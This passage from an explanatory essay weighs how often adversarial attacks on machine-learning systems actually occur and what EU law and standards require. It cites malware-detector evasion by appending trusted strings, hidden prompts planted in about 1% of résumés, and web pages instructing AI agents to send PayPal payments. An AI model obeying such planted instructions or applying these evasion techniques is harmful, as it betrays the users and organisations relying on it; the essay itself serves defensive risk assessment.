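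Raff and colleagues applied these ideas to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and invoice the government for $77 million. In-person registration could have made this fraud much harder. In another, someone with a copy of Cylance's antivirus software could find strings that its detector trusted and add them to malware. Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a more robust model in the Cylance case, because home users can buy the product and study it. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

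### What real attackers do

The cost argument depends on attacks being rare, and there is some evidence that gradient-based attacks are. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples. They also described Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers combine learned models with other rules. The first layers block attackers who send many queries, few events reach the deep networks at the bottom, and the verdict is delayed. An attacker has to get past every layer and cannot easily tell which one stopped an attempt.

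Researchers rarely measure the money or effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers count queries instead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

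An empty incident database is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a detector does not record attacks that fool it. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for network intrusion but adds no new search for incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a few bytes of a file to fool a deployed system. This shows that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, but not that criminals use them.

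There are now counts of attempted attacks on language models. An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, without using gradients and with little skill. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found pages with complete instructions for making an AI agent send a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The 32% rise does not show how common injections are or how many of them work.

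Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden prompts in about 1% of them, or roughly 2,000. For a company that screens applications with a language model, 1% is a rough estimate of the attack rate, a hundred times the lower rate in the example of models A and B. One undeserved interview also does much less damage than a leaked customer database.

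Evidence from AI agents is growing too. The security organisation OWASP listed mostly plausible threats in its 2025 report on agents, and a year later it listed documented vulnerabilities and breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The counts should be read with care, because a security advisory records a flaw whether or not anyone exploited it. OWASP also ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to language model applications, although Coker (2026) describes the number of incidents as limited in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The high rank makes sense if it reflects how easily the attacks succeed and how much harm they could do.

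### When attackers respond to the defence

The main objection to putting a fixed attack rate into a risk formula is that attacks on a car, unlike fog, may become more common because the car handles them badly. A rate measured last year reflects the defences, prices and targets of that year, and attackers can change their behaviour when any of these change.

This can happen abruptly, as in the following simple model. Suppose a successful attack earns the attacker 500, so an attempt is worth 450 on average against model A and 200 against model B. Attackers try only if an attempt costs less than it is worth.

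| Cost of one attempt | Do they attack A? | Do they attack B? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | No | No |
| 300 | Yes | No |
| 100 | Yes | Yes |

When an attempt costs 500, neither model has any incidents, so a designer who relies on the incident record will choose A because it makes fewer ordinary errors. If a new tool lowers the cost to 300, attackers start attacking A without warning but still don't attack B. The evaluation had already shown that they would target A first. A lower success rate can also reduce the number of attempts, so the factors in the expected-loss formula are not independent.

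@IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports that Google expects indirect prompt injections to become more common and more sophisticated. Google's researchers reason that attackers weigh costs against benefits. AI systems are becoming more valuable targets, and attackers are starting to automate their work with agents, which makes each attempt cheaper. Raff and colleagues also concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so robustness belongs in the company's long-term plans.

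A designer can still use the break-even rate, even though the objection is right about forecasts. To choose between models A and B, the designer must judge whether attacks could exceed one in 5,000 inputs before there is time to notice and switch models. A company that runs its own spam filter and can replace it overnight may reasonably choose A and monitor for attacks. A manufacturer whose model is inside a million cars cannot switch so quickly, and should probably plan for a much higher attack rate than it has seen. If a single successful attack could do irreversible harm, watching for the first attacks is no protection, and the designer has to rely on the success rate and the possible damage.

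### What laws and standards require

Klemenc and Trittenbach complained in 2023 that regulators demanded an assessment of the risk from attacks without explaining how to make one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still leaves the method largely unspecified. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an attack success rate alone is not a risk assessment under the Act.

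Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not an ordinary spam filter. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, number of attempts or maximum attack success rate.

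Two other articles make the provider fill part of that gap. Article 9 requires the provider to choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

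Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article sets no pass mark. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help providers comply, which is more specific about the attacker. Under the code, evaluators should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, but providers define which level of risk is acceptable.

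Three technical standards similarly set no attack strength or maximum success rate for all systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 for voluntary use, recommends that organisations evaluate and document security and resilience, but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. TS 104 223, a 2025 specification from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to security-test models before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks.

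Regulators could hardly set one threshold for every system, because the break-even rate for a résumé filter has little to do with the one for a medical scanner. But providers left to set their own thresholds could claim to meet them by running an easy test, such as a static attack set with a success rate near zero. Article 55's reference to the state of the art arguably rules this out for the largest models, since researchers have repeatedly shown how little static tests reveal. For high-risk systems, a regulator would have to argue that such a threshold was not appropriate to the system's purpose.
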